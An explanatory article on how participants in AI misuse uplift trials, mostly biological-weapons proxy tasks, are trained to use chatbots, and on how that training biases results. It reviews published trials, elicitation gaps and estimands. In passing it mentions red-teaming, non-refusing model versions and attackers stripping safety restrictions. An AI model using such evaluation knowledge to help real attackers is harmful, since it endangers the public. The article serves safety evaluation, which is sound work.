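# Training participants to use AI models before misuse uplift trials

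## What an uplift trial measures and how participants' skill enters the result

A misuse uplift trial measures how much an AI model would help people carry out a harmful project. Researchers recruit volunteers and give them all the same task. Some can use an AI model (a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude) and the internet, while the rest can use only the internet. Uplift is the improvement in performance caused by access to the model. Most published trials concern biological weapons, and a few concern chemical weapons or hacking. Volunteers work on safer substitutes for building weapons, such as growing cells or answering questions about viruses, which require some of the same skills.

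Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses. For example, researchers at the think tank RAND mean any increase in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the notion "not well defined" and recommends that trials describe how AI changes people's behaviour instead of giving a single yes-or-no answer. Uplift can also be zero or negative, since some trials find that the model does not help.

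### Why benchmark scores are not enough

Developers already test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmarks are quick, and anyone can rerun them on a new model. For a while, low scores were also reassuring about risk, because a model that knew less than a virologist was unlikely to stand in for one. Benchmarks no longer provide that reassurance. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a February 2026 post by the evaluation organisation METR.

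A high benchmark score doesn't measure what a beginner can do with the model. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical vocabulary. A beginner at a laboratory bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the model's reply and then do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site in which models that did very well on biology benchmarks did not make beginners significantly more likely to complete the main laboratory sequence.

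Red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous material out of a model, has a different weakness. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises stop once the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely compare that text with what the same person could have found through a search engine.

Developers are the most direct users of uplift results, because their published safety policies tie safeguards to what a model enables people to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Governments have an interest too. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most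 advanced models, and that laws in New York and California require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly. A company may release a model with too little protection if a trial understates uplift, or block legitimate biologists from getting answers they need if the trial overstates it.

### Random assignment and the two arms

Researchers decide at random which participants get the model. If volunteers chose for themselves, keen and technically minded people might choose the AI, and researchers would then mistake their advantages for an effect of the model. On average, random assignment spreads patience, dexterity and prior knowledge evenly across the groups, so a difference in results larger than chance would produce must come from access to the model.

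The group with the model is the AI arm, and the comparison group is the internet arm. In the Active Site trial, the internet arm could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI arm could use the same websites plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The internet arm is left so well equipped because a real attacker already has a search engine, and the trial is meant to measure what the model adds. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that any effect of AI is "always relative to something". Participants in the internet arm also must not use chatbots, because anyone who secretly does so and benefits raises that arm's success rate and lowers the measured uplift. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's internet arm admitted to occasional use, and excluding them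 did not change the conclusions.

But a trial randomizes only access to the model, so a participant in the AI arm who hardly opens the chatbot still counts as a member of that arm. Hong and colleagues recorded individual totals from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) over eight weeks. A trial therefore estimates the effect of offering a model to people who use it as its participants did.

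### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Write P(success | AI, s) for the probability that a person with the AI model succeeds at the task, when that person's skill in using AI is s. Write P(success | internet) for the probability of success with the internet alone. Uplift as a difference is

P(success | AI, s) − P(success | internet)

and uplift as a ratio is

P(success | AI, s) ÷ P(success | internet).

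The skill s appears only in the first term, because people in the internet arm have no model to use. Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% succeed with the model if they are poor at using it, and 45% if they are good at it.

| Who is in the AI arm | AI arm | Internet arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled users | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Half unskilled, half skilled | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 points | 1.88 |
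| Skilled users | 45% | 20% | 25 points | 2.25 |

The model is the same in every row. Reports of a 10-point uplift and a 25-point uplift would both be correct, each for its own participants. The middle row is closest to what most trials produce, because volunteers differ in skill and the published figure is an average over whatever mix of skill levels resulted from recruitment or training.

In this invented example, going from unskilled to skilled users multiplies the ratio by 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate an Anthropic trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons. The ratio of average scores was 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which is also a difference of about 1.5 times. If skill had as large an effect as in the example, changing the participants could move the result as much as changing the model. Vaccaro and colleagues include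 users' familiarity or training with the model among the conditions that researchers should specify in advance and, where possible, vary on purpose.

Low skill also makes a real effect harder to detect. By the standard calculation, a trial needs roughly 290 people in each arm for an 80% chance of finding the 10-point difference statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and about 50 in each arm for the 25-point difference. With 75 people in each arm, researchers would probably miss the 10-point difference and almost certainly find the 25-point one.

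The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions of the same result. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but the first adds one success per hundred people and the second adds forty. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units, so it can be compared across tasks. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating this as a warning that the model has created a new capability. The proposal makes sense for true probabilities but is risky with small samples. If the true success rate in the internet arm is 10%, an arm of eight people will have no successes about 43% of the time, and at least one published trial had arms of eight.

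A third measure, the odds ratio, is easily confused with the plain ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance of success gives odds of 0.25 and a 45% chance gives odds of about 0.82. For skilled users in the example, the odds ratio is therefore about 3.3, while the plain ratio is 2.25. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the company Scale AI and the non-profit research organisation SecureBio. It describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but the accompanying confidence interval is for an odds ratio. The adjusted accuracies, about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, give a plain ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

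### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through how a person asks, what material they supply and how they follow up. Suppose someone with a sick houseplant types that its leaves are turning yellow, and the model lists too much water, too little light and a shortage of iron as possible causes. A photograph showing yellow leaves with green veins would have pointed the model towards iron, but the user never learns that they can upload one. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do on a task and what participants obtain from it. If the model names the right cause 80% of the time from a photograph and 50% from the typed description, the gap is 30 percentage points.

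Something similar may have happened in the laboratory. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped them troubleshoot. It is unclear how much this hurt their results. The number of images a participant uploaded did not predict success at growing cells, but participants chose when to upload, and those in trouble may have had more reason to. METR gives the same example and adds that settling the matter will take more data.

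To measure the gap, researchers need an estimate of what the model can do at its best. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the AI attempts the task by itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone scored 0.605 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, while novices using models scored 0.422. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, novices using models scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. A model's score by itself is therefore better read as a minimum for what someone could get out of it than as a maximum. For laboratory work, researchers lack even that minimum, because a chatbot cannot carry out the physical steps by itself.

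### Skill with AI and knowledge of the subject

Some of the shortfall arises after the model answers, when a participant rejects a correct answer or acts on a wrong one. Avoiding those mistakes often takes knowledge of the subject, which is separate from skill with AI. An experienced gardener may never have used a chatbot, while an office worker who uses one all day, and knows to upload the photograph, may be unable to tell that the suggested remedy would kill the plant. A novice in an uplift trial has little or no experience in the subject of the task but may have experience with AI.

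Hong and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons why their participants gained so little. Novices may lack the background to recognise a bad answer or to know what to ask next, and they may also have lacked the prompting skill to draw out what the models could do. Subject knowledge helps people in both arms, and random assignment balances it between them, whereas AI skill helps only in the AI arm. But if researchers teach the AI arm how to use a model and include some biology in the lesson, they raise the first term of the formula for a reason unrelated to the model. Subject knowledge that reaches participants through AI training is called leakage, and a reader can mistake its effect for an effect of the model.

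AI skill and subject expertise overlap somewhat. For example, asking a second model to check the first one's answer is an AI skill, but it can partly replace the expertise needed to check it oneself.

Not every disappointing result should be attributed to the users. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Active Site transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In a task that required choosing DNA fragments that fit together, 27 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials used a wrong combination, and the models had often given incorrect advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those errors and handled poorly written prompts much better. This suggests that the effect of s varies between models. The 30% and 45% in the example might be much closer together with a model that handles poorly written prompts well, though newer models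 can also do more things that a beginner would not think to ask for.

### Onboarding and coaching

Researchers can influence s before the trial begins. Onboarding is everything they do before the task to prepare participants to use the model, such as giving them a tutorial, practice, written guidance or an introduction to the interface. Coaching goes beyond general instruction, for instance by giving participants prompts written for the task or advice from staff during the trial. Telling participants that the model can read photographs is onboarding, but telling them to photograph their cells on the second day and ask whether the cells are ready to divide is coaching, and also teaches them some biology. A trial that includes coaching partly measures the staff's help.

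The right amount of preparation depends on which people the risk assessment is about. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a complete newcomer to generative AI would probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial can understate uplift if participants have had too little preparation and fail at things that a motivated attacker would soon have learned to do with the model. It can also overstate uplift if preparation gives participants skills, ready-made prompts or subject knowledge that the attacker would not have had.

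## How published misuse trials prepared their participants

Researchers have prepared participants in misuse trials very differently. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a test of GPT-4, participants were trained in elicitation and could ask expert facilitators questions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, where volunteers received little instruction but an expert helped when they got stuck. Zhang and colleagues encouraged their participants to use models but report no tutorial. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in the Active Site trial a four-hour course.

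| Trial | Participants | Task | Preparation for using AI | AI arm against internet arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Five written research tasks, up to 5 hours in all | Training in elicitation, time to get used to the model, expert facilitators | Accuracy 0.88 points higher (biologists) and 0.25 points higher (students) on a 10-point scale |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 laboratory employees new to bench work | Three-day experiment with bacteria | Encouragement to use one feature, expert help when stuck | 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 finished within two attempts |
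| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, some with prompting experience | Biology questions and coding, up to 13 hours per task | Encouragement, advice to use one feature sparingly | About 17% against 5% accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks | Four-hour course for everyone | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core tasks |

We can't tell from these four trials how much training contributed, because none of the teams assigned it at random. In the last two columns, the trial with a four-hour course found no uplift on its main measure, while the trial with no reported tutorial found a lot. But the two trials also differed in their participants, models, time allowed and tasks. Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly typed answers to questions, which a chatbot can do by itself, while Active Site's had to keep human cells alive.

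### OpenAI's training in elicitation

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, a random half could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, so each arm had 25 people. Everyone worked through five written research tasks, one for each stage of producing and releasing a biological weapon, in a supervised session of up to five hours. An outside specialist in biological threats scored the answers without knowing who had used the model, and a second specialist confirmed the scores.

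OpenAI wanted to know the most that GPT-4 could contribute, so it made thorough elicitation one of the study's three design principles. Staff taught participants the best practices for getting good answers from a language model and the failure modes to avoid. (Taking an invented reference at face value would be one example.) Participants also had time to get used to the model and ask expert facilitators questions. OpenAI describes the questions together with this familiarisation period, so the facilitators' help looks more like onboarding than coaching.

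Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy, on a ten-point scale, than biologists with the internet alone. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. Graders also scored completeness, meaning whether an answer included the practical details needed to carry out the steps. GPT-4 users scored higher on this by 0.82 points among biologists and 0.41 points among students. None of these differences was statistically significant. By the standard calculation, a trial with 25 people in each arm has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is usually considered large.

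OpenAI gave the biologists, but not the students, a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The biologists may have gained more because of the model, because they knew what to ask and could spot a bad answer, or both. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had planned, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

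OpenAI suggested that some of the difference in completeness scores could arise because GPT-4 tends to write at length, while people searching the web do not always write down every relevant detail they find. If so, training could make this bias worse, because a participant who learns to ask for exhaustive answers and paste them in will score well for completeness whether or not they could act on them.

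The participants also had little time to apply what they had been taught. Half of them finished all five tasks in about three hours, and only two of the 100 ran out of time. OpenAI gave each person the tasks in a random order, partly in case people got better at using the model during the session. It listed the time limit as a weakness of the study because a real attacker would not have one. For security reasons, participants could not use GPT-4's web browsing or data analysis, so even a very skilled user could not have gotten everything out of the model that a member of the public could.

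A 2024 red-team study from RAND had concluded that language models did not increase access to information about biological attacks. OpenAI suggested that its own results might have differed because it used the research version of GPT-4, a larger sample, different scoring, and shorter tasks done by individuals rather than teams. It did not mention the training it gave participants, although better-prepared users could also explain the difference.

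### Expert help in the Los Alamos pilot

The Los Alamos researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab, a laboratory for handling liquids and living material. They had to get *E. coli* bacteria to take up a ring of DNA and then produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The task took three days, and participants who failed could try a second time. Five randomly chosen participants had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

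While developing the study, the team gave early volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see through a camera, listen and talk, because the researchers thought untrained people might respond better to spoken and visual guidance than to text. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly ended up reading the text. Some disliked the voice or complained that the assistant kept interrupting with questions, and some had trouble aiming the camera at their workspace. The assistant also repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have.

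*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that these volunteers had received only general instructions on using the system. Some of their difficulties look easy to fix with a short practice session, since a person can learn to position a camera in a few minutes and can ask a chatbot to stop interrupting. But in the case of the red button, a lesson could at most have made volunteers more suspicious of the advice.

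The team dealt with these problems by changing the interface. In the reported trial, participants typed their questions to o1, and the researchers encouraged them to use "deep research", a mode in which ChatGPT searches the web at length and writes a report. The imaginary buttons seemed to go away, but participants complained that the answers were too detailed and that sifting through them slowed the experiment down. Asking for a shorter answer is about the simplest technique that onboarding could cover, but the researchers describe no tutorial for this version.

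The researchers coached participants who got stuck. An expert offered help, such as with wording another prompt, while trying not to give away the next step. Anyone who could go no further received brief guidance before a second attempt. Participants in the internet arm could also get help, though it cannot have been about prompting. The researchers do not report how much help each arm received.

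On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT (the AI arm) completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it (the internet arm). If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least that large in the AI arm's favour about 26% of the time. After second attempts, four people in the AI arm and three in the internet arm had completed all three days. Laboratory analysis then found proinsulin in samples from three people in the AI arm and two in the internet arm.

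The gap shrank from two people to one after participants received guidance and tried again. This would be expected if a helpful expert gives the internet arm some of what the model gives the AI arm, but with five people in each arm, it could easily be chance. The researchers warned against taking the internet arm's success rate at face value because they had decided to help people who were stuck. They recommended that future studies set a clear standard for when observers may step in.

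### Scale AI and SecureBio's encouragement without a tutorial

Zhang and colleagues studied two groups. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice biology questions over two months. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on longer coding and design tasks. They typically did one task each, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for the longest task.

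Zhang and colleagues describe the working procedure step by step, including the timer and the document for notes, but mention no tutorial, practice session or prompting guide. They encouraged people in the AI condition to use the models. However, they advised them to make sparing use of Gemini Deep Research, Google's tool for searching the web and writing long reports, and limited them to one request an hour. Participants used it in 37.5% of the tasks they did with AI. No one can say how much higher that figure would have been without the advice.

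Although there was no tutorial, some people in both groups had already worked on evaluating language models or on prompt engineering, which means designing requests so that a model answers well. The researchers say their pool extended to "expert red teamers", people practised at getting models to misbehave. They do not report how many red teamers took part or how they scored, so a reader cannot separate their results from those of ordinary users.

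The group of ten also got plenty of practice. The study's allocation of questions implies that they gave about 394 answers, or roughly 40 each, and used a model for about half of them. They were allowed 90 minutes or more per question, so they could have spent considerably more time with the models than any tutorial in these trials provided.

People with models were more accurate on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 0.277, against 0.051 for people without models and 0.222 for experts using the internet. On the eighth set, a long virology design task, people with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed the need for a literature search, which a model could have helped with.

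Novices using models scored lower than a model alone on a test of molecular biology methods, as they had on LAB-Bench. The best model scored 0.492 and the assisted novices scored 0.253. On a test about handling human pathogens, assisted novices scored about the same as the average model (0.413 and 0.411). Humanity's Last Exam remains the clear exception.

These comparisons used simple prompts. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers gave each model only the question and the answer options, with no worked examples. A novice who pasted each molecular biology question into the best model and copied its answer could have expected to score nearly twice what the novices actually scored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants generally used poor strategies. That seems right, though a little unfair, because participants could not know in advance which model would be best.

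Part of the trouble may have been deciding when to believe the models. Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify participants' written notes. In the AI condition, about 81% of the notes showed someone asking a model directly for the answer, 83% showed an attempt to verify what it had written, and about half expressed doubt about which model to trust. (The researchers present these as shares of participants, but the percentages fit a total of 77, and the study had only 57 people. They may have counted some people once for each set of tasks.) People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This complicates the usual advice to check everything a chatbot writes, because a novice who checks a correct answer may wrongly reject it.

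The notes also contain misunderstandings that a short introduction might have cleared up. One participant wrote that models were poor at questions needing recent information because they had no internet access, although the study provided Deep Research, which can search the web. Another found a model's answers long and unclear, and later remarked that they could have asked for simpler ones. A third got only generic suggestions at first, and learned by trial and error to ask for the exact details they needed. The researchers published one randomly chosen note per condition for each set of tasks, so it is unclear how common such experiences were.

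### Active Site's four-hour course

Of the four, Active Site described its participants' preparation most thoroughly, and its trial was by far the longest. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

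Participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks made up the core sequence, which stands in for building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received goals but no instructions for reaching them, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not study the topics at home or use the models outside sessions.

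Before the sessions began, participants took a four-hour introduction to language models that was not specific to any one company's product. Hong and colleagues report that it covered best practices and prompt engineering. In self-paced interactive exercises, participants tried out features such as image analysis and document reading, and practised guarding against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The exercises used general scenarios with some connection to biology and avoided examples from the study. Participants also received documents on effective prompting.

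The researchers said they aimed to give participants a common baseline of familiarity with language models, which is a more modest goal than making them as skilled as possible. The training was correspondingly short, at four hours, or under 3% of the 156 hours that followed. Hong and colleagues mention no refresher, even though participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, late in the trial. They also report no competence check, so a reader cannot tell how much participants had learned by the end of the course.

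Hong and colleagues are inconsistent about who was trained. Their definitions of the two arms give the AI arm models "with LLM training" and the internet arm the internet alone, as if only the AI arm had taken the course. In three other places they state that everyone took it before randomisation. The appendices do not describe the course. It is much more likely that both arms were trained, because the course took place before anyone had been assigned to an arm. If only the AI arm had taken it, the result would include the effect of the course and any leakage from its exercises.

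In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet arm. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial of this size would probably also have missed a doubling of the AI arm's odds due to better training.

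The results on individual tasks look more favorable to the models. In the AI arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet arm, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059 in a one-sided test). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025), although the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. The AI arm also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

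Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives higher success rates for the AI arm at producing virus (18% against 12%) and measuring RNA (10% against 7%). The AI arm did slightly worse only at assembling DNA (16% against 18%). The summary does not mention the four-hour course, so people who read only the summary would not know that the participants had any training.

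Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Although they carried out this analysis after seeing the results, it gives a better idea of the likely effect than the core sequence does because it draws on many more successes.

### How Active Site's participants used the models

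People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and spent more time with the models than on any single website. They still watched a lot of video, and participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The researchers suggest that skills such as keeping cells free of contamination may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

The course had covered image analysis, so the 40% of the AI arm who never uploaded an image had presumably learned that they could, unless they skipped that part of the self-paced exercises. But they may not have thought to do it at the bench three weeks later. The 40% is a maximum, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Anthropic's, which accounted for about a quarter of all use. Anyone who sent images only to Claude was therefore counted as never having uploaded one.

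Heavier users were not clearly more successful. Hong and colleagues tested this on the cell task, the only core task with enough successes to analyse. Participants whose use per session was one standard deviation higher had 1.39 times the odds of success (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73). For images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). They write that people who used the models more "did not perform better" and take this as evidence against a simple relationship between amount of use and success.

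That is somewhat stronger than the numbers justify. An odds ratio of 1.39 suggests that heavier users did better, but the interval is compatible with both a strong relationship and none. The amount of text is also a poor measure of skill. Skilled use could involve less text, since a precise question may need only one reply, while someone who is struggling may fill pages.

Self-reported experience with language models before the trial did not predict success in the AI arm either (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.46 to 1.31), though it may be a poor measure of how well participants could use a model for laboratory work. Participants already felt fairly comfortable with the technology, and both arms rated its ease of use at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Non-verbal reasoning, measured with a standard puzzle test at the end of the trial, was the only trait clearly associated with success, and it appeared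 to matter about equally in both arms.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them. People in the internet arm, who had taken the same course but could not use the models, became more convinced that the models would have helped. Frustration and effort were similar in the two arms, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI arm's disappointment to the models' limits rather than the difficulty of the work. But people who never found better ways to use the models would also have been disappointed.

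The transcripts suggest that the answer depends on the task. Participants readily obtained step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the AI arm first requested materials sooner than the internet arm but was no quicker to request the right ones, apparently because the models gave bad advice about fragments. Better prompting might have avoided some of the errors, but a general lesson on hallucinations evidently did not protect participants from the rest.

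Four hours may not have given participants enough prompting skill, so Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies provide stronger and more frequent training. They accept that their trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, adds that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. The same co-author says that future trials still have to solve several problems, including how to get novices to elicit what new models can do.

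## Choosing how much training fits the actor of concern

The right amount of training depends on whose uplift a trial is meant to measure, so researchers have to decide that before they can plan a tutorial. A four-hour course is too much for a trial about people who have never used a chatbot, and may be far too little for one about someone who will spend a month learning to use it. The definition of the estimand, the statistical term for the exact quantity researchers want to estimate, should specify the people, the task and how well those people use AI.

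One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often mix up two questions: how well people can do a task with AI today, and how well they would do it a few years after a model's release, once they are much better at using AI. Safety decisions often depend on the second. Adding the performance of complete beginners at the low end and the model's full ability at the high end gives four estimands.

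### Four estimands and the preparation that matches each

A first-time user has never used a chatbot before the day of the task. To estimate this person's uplift, researchers should recruit people with no AI experience and give them only a login. Recruitment matters more than teaching here, because researchers cannot remove experience that volunteers already have. Few risk assessments are about such a person, because anyone determined enough to attempt a weapon would keep using the model after the first day. The estimate is mainly useful as a lower limit.

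The typical current user has used chatbots but has never studied how to get the most out of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to define their population by AI literacy as well as subject expertise, and to report how closely the participants match it. A course would make participants more skilled than the typical user. Researchers should still explain anything peculiar to the trial, such as a custom chat window, because people struggling with an unfamiliar interface perform worse than they would at home. They should also specify the date to which this estimand applies, because, as another practitioner pointed out, the same people would be more familiar with AI six months later.

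The motivated actor wants the outcome and has weeks to learn. Training that matches this actor covers what that person could plausibly find or work out alone in that time, such as general techniques for questioning a model, practice on unrelated tasks and any free online guide. It excludes prompts researchers have written for the task. A short practical test before the trial can show whether participants reached the intended level.

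Motivation is harder to supply, because volunteers paid by the hour have little reason to teach themselves more than they need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, suggests paying bonuses for reaching milestones. Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses also give the internet arm a reason to cheat.

The fourth estimand is the most help the model could give anyone. To estimate it, researchers can use anything that helps, including experienced prompters, prompts tested on the task in advance, several models checking one another, and versions of the models that do not refuse. Staff may elicit answers from the model but should not supply the answers themselves.

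The phrase "maximal capability evaluation" often means something closer to the third estimand, although it sounds like the fourth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, uses the phrase for tests of what particular kinds of attacker could get from a model under good conditions. The attackers range from sophisticated groups that can remove a model's safety restrictions to people who rely on common tools and well-known tricks. The report recommends matching elicitation effort to what the relevant attackers would realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Under this advice, a trial about a lone amateur would need much less preparation than one about a well-funded group, although both would count as "maximal".

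### How a mismatch biases the result

Write g(s) for the success rate of the AI arm when its members have skill s. (This is the same quantity as P(success | AI, s).) The trial measures uplift at the participants' skill, s_trial:

g(s_trial) − P(success | internet)

The risk assessment needs uplift at the actor's skill, s_actor:

g(s_actor) − P(success | internet)

Subtracting the second from the first removes the internet term and leaves the bias:

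bias = g(s_trial) − g(s_actor)

The trial understates the actor's uplift if the bias is negative and overstates it if the bias is positive. If researchers report uplift as a ratio, they misstate it by a factor of g(s_trial) ÷ g(s_actor).

Suppose 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, and 35% of participants in the AI arm succeed after a short course, so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points. The table compares this result with the true uplift for four invented actors.

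| Actor | Success rate with the model | True uplift | Bias of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-time user | 30% | 10 points | +5 points |
| Typical current user | 35% | 15 points | 0 |
| Motivated actor after weeks of learning | 45% | 25 points | −10 points |
| The most the model could give anyone | 60% | 40 points | −25 points |

The same trial overstates uplift for one actor and understates it for two others, so whether its participants had too much or too little training depends on the actor of concern.

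### What makes a trial understate uplift

A trial can underestimate uplift if its participants get no training but the actor would have practised. A short trial can have a similar effect, because participants are still learning to use the model when it ends. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 people without expertise wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some started with an AI model, and others used only the internet. The first session lasted six hours. Participants knew the model only by an invented name, so they could not have looked up other users' advice on it, as a real attacker could. The results met the researchers' criteria for material uplift only for radiological weapons, and the researchers retrained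 the model before wider release.

Gupta and colleagues tried to account for the short session in the scoring. They reminded the experts who rated the plans that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and asked them not to mark down brief notes if the writer could probably have filled in the details. This makes up for participants' limited writing time but not for their lack of practice with the model, because raters cannot know what the model would have answered if participants had asked better questions.

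A longer trial would help the internet arm too, since people with weeks to spare can also learn more from textbooks and videos. The bias expression covers only the AI arm and assumes that the internet arm succeeds as often as the actor would without AI. Suppose a longer trial would raise the AI arm's success rate by 15 percentage points and the internet arm's by 10. The short trial would then understate uplift by 5 points, while the bias expression would put the error at 15.

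Trial results can begin to understate uplift after the trial ends. METR notes that outside developers may need months to build tools and techniques that make a model more useful. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time. More training during the trial cannot solve this problem because the techniques have not been developed yet.

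### What makes a trial overstate uplift

A trial overstates uplift when participants get more help using the model than the actor would have. Prompts written for the task are the clearest case, because their writer already knew which questions mattered. A curated workflow can have the same effect if researchers test several ways of using the models, then tell participants which model to ask at each stage, what to photograph and when to get a second opinion. The actor would have to learn this by trial and error. But if a similar workflow is easy to find online, giving it to participants only saves them search time.

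Advice from staff has to count as human expertise even when it is about how to use the chatbot. In the example of the houseplant with yellow leaves, suppose a staff member suggests asking about iron, and the model then explains how to treat an iron shortage. The transcript shows a good answer from the model, but the staff member made the diagnosis. An attacker with the same model and no adviser might not have thought to ask about iron.

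Giving both arms the same help only partly solves the problem, because the trial then compares a model plus an expert with the internet plus an expert. That is the right comparison only for an attacker who has an expert to consult, and it could understate uplift for someone working alone. For example, if staff help raises success from 20% to 40% in the internet arm and from 45% to 50% in the AI arm, the measured uplift falls from 25 percentage points to 10.

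Staff can support participants without coaching them. In the Amazon study, each facilitator looked after roughly 5 to 15 people, checking in on them and fixing technical problems. Fixing a frozen screen gives a participant no information about the task. But the facilitators also reviewed each plan for completeness at the end of the session, and if a participant filled a gap because a facilitator pointed it out, the score partly reflects the facilitator's help.

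Trials also remove obstacles that have nothing to do with AI. The Frontier Model Forum notes that participants receive a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which an attacker would have to supply. If only one attacker in ten could get the materials, and the model didn't help with this, an uplift of 25 percentage points in the trial would become 2.5 points outside it, though the ratio between the two success rates would stay the same. Researchers should correct for this when they estimate risk rather than by training participants less, because these obstacles are separate from how well someone can use AI.

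### Whether to train participants at all

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several people who had run uplift studies. Most thought that participants in tests of maximal capability should have some training in AI, previous familiarity with it, or both. Results depend on how well people use the tools, and training can make participants more alike, which reduces random variation.

These are good reasons to train people when the actor is motivated or when researchers want to measure the most a model can help. They do not apply to a trial of first-time users, because training would remove the inexperience that researchers want to study. The interviewees may also have been too willing to accept familiarity with models as a substitute for training. In the Active Site trial, people who reported more experience with language models were not clearly more successful, so years of casual use may not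 teach someone to troubleshoot an experiment with a chatbot.

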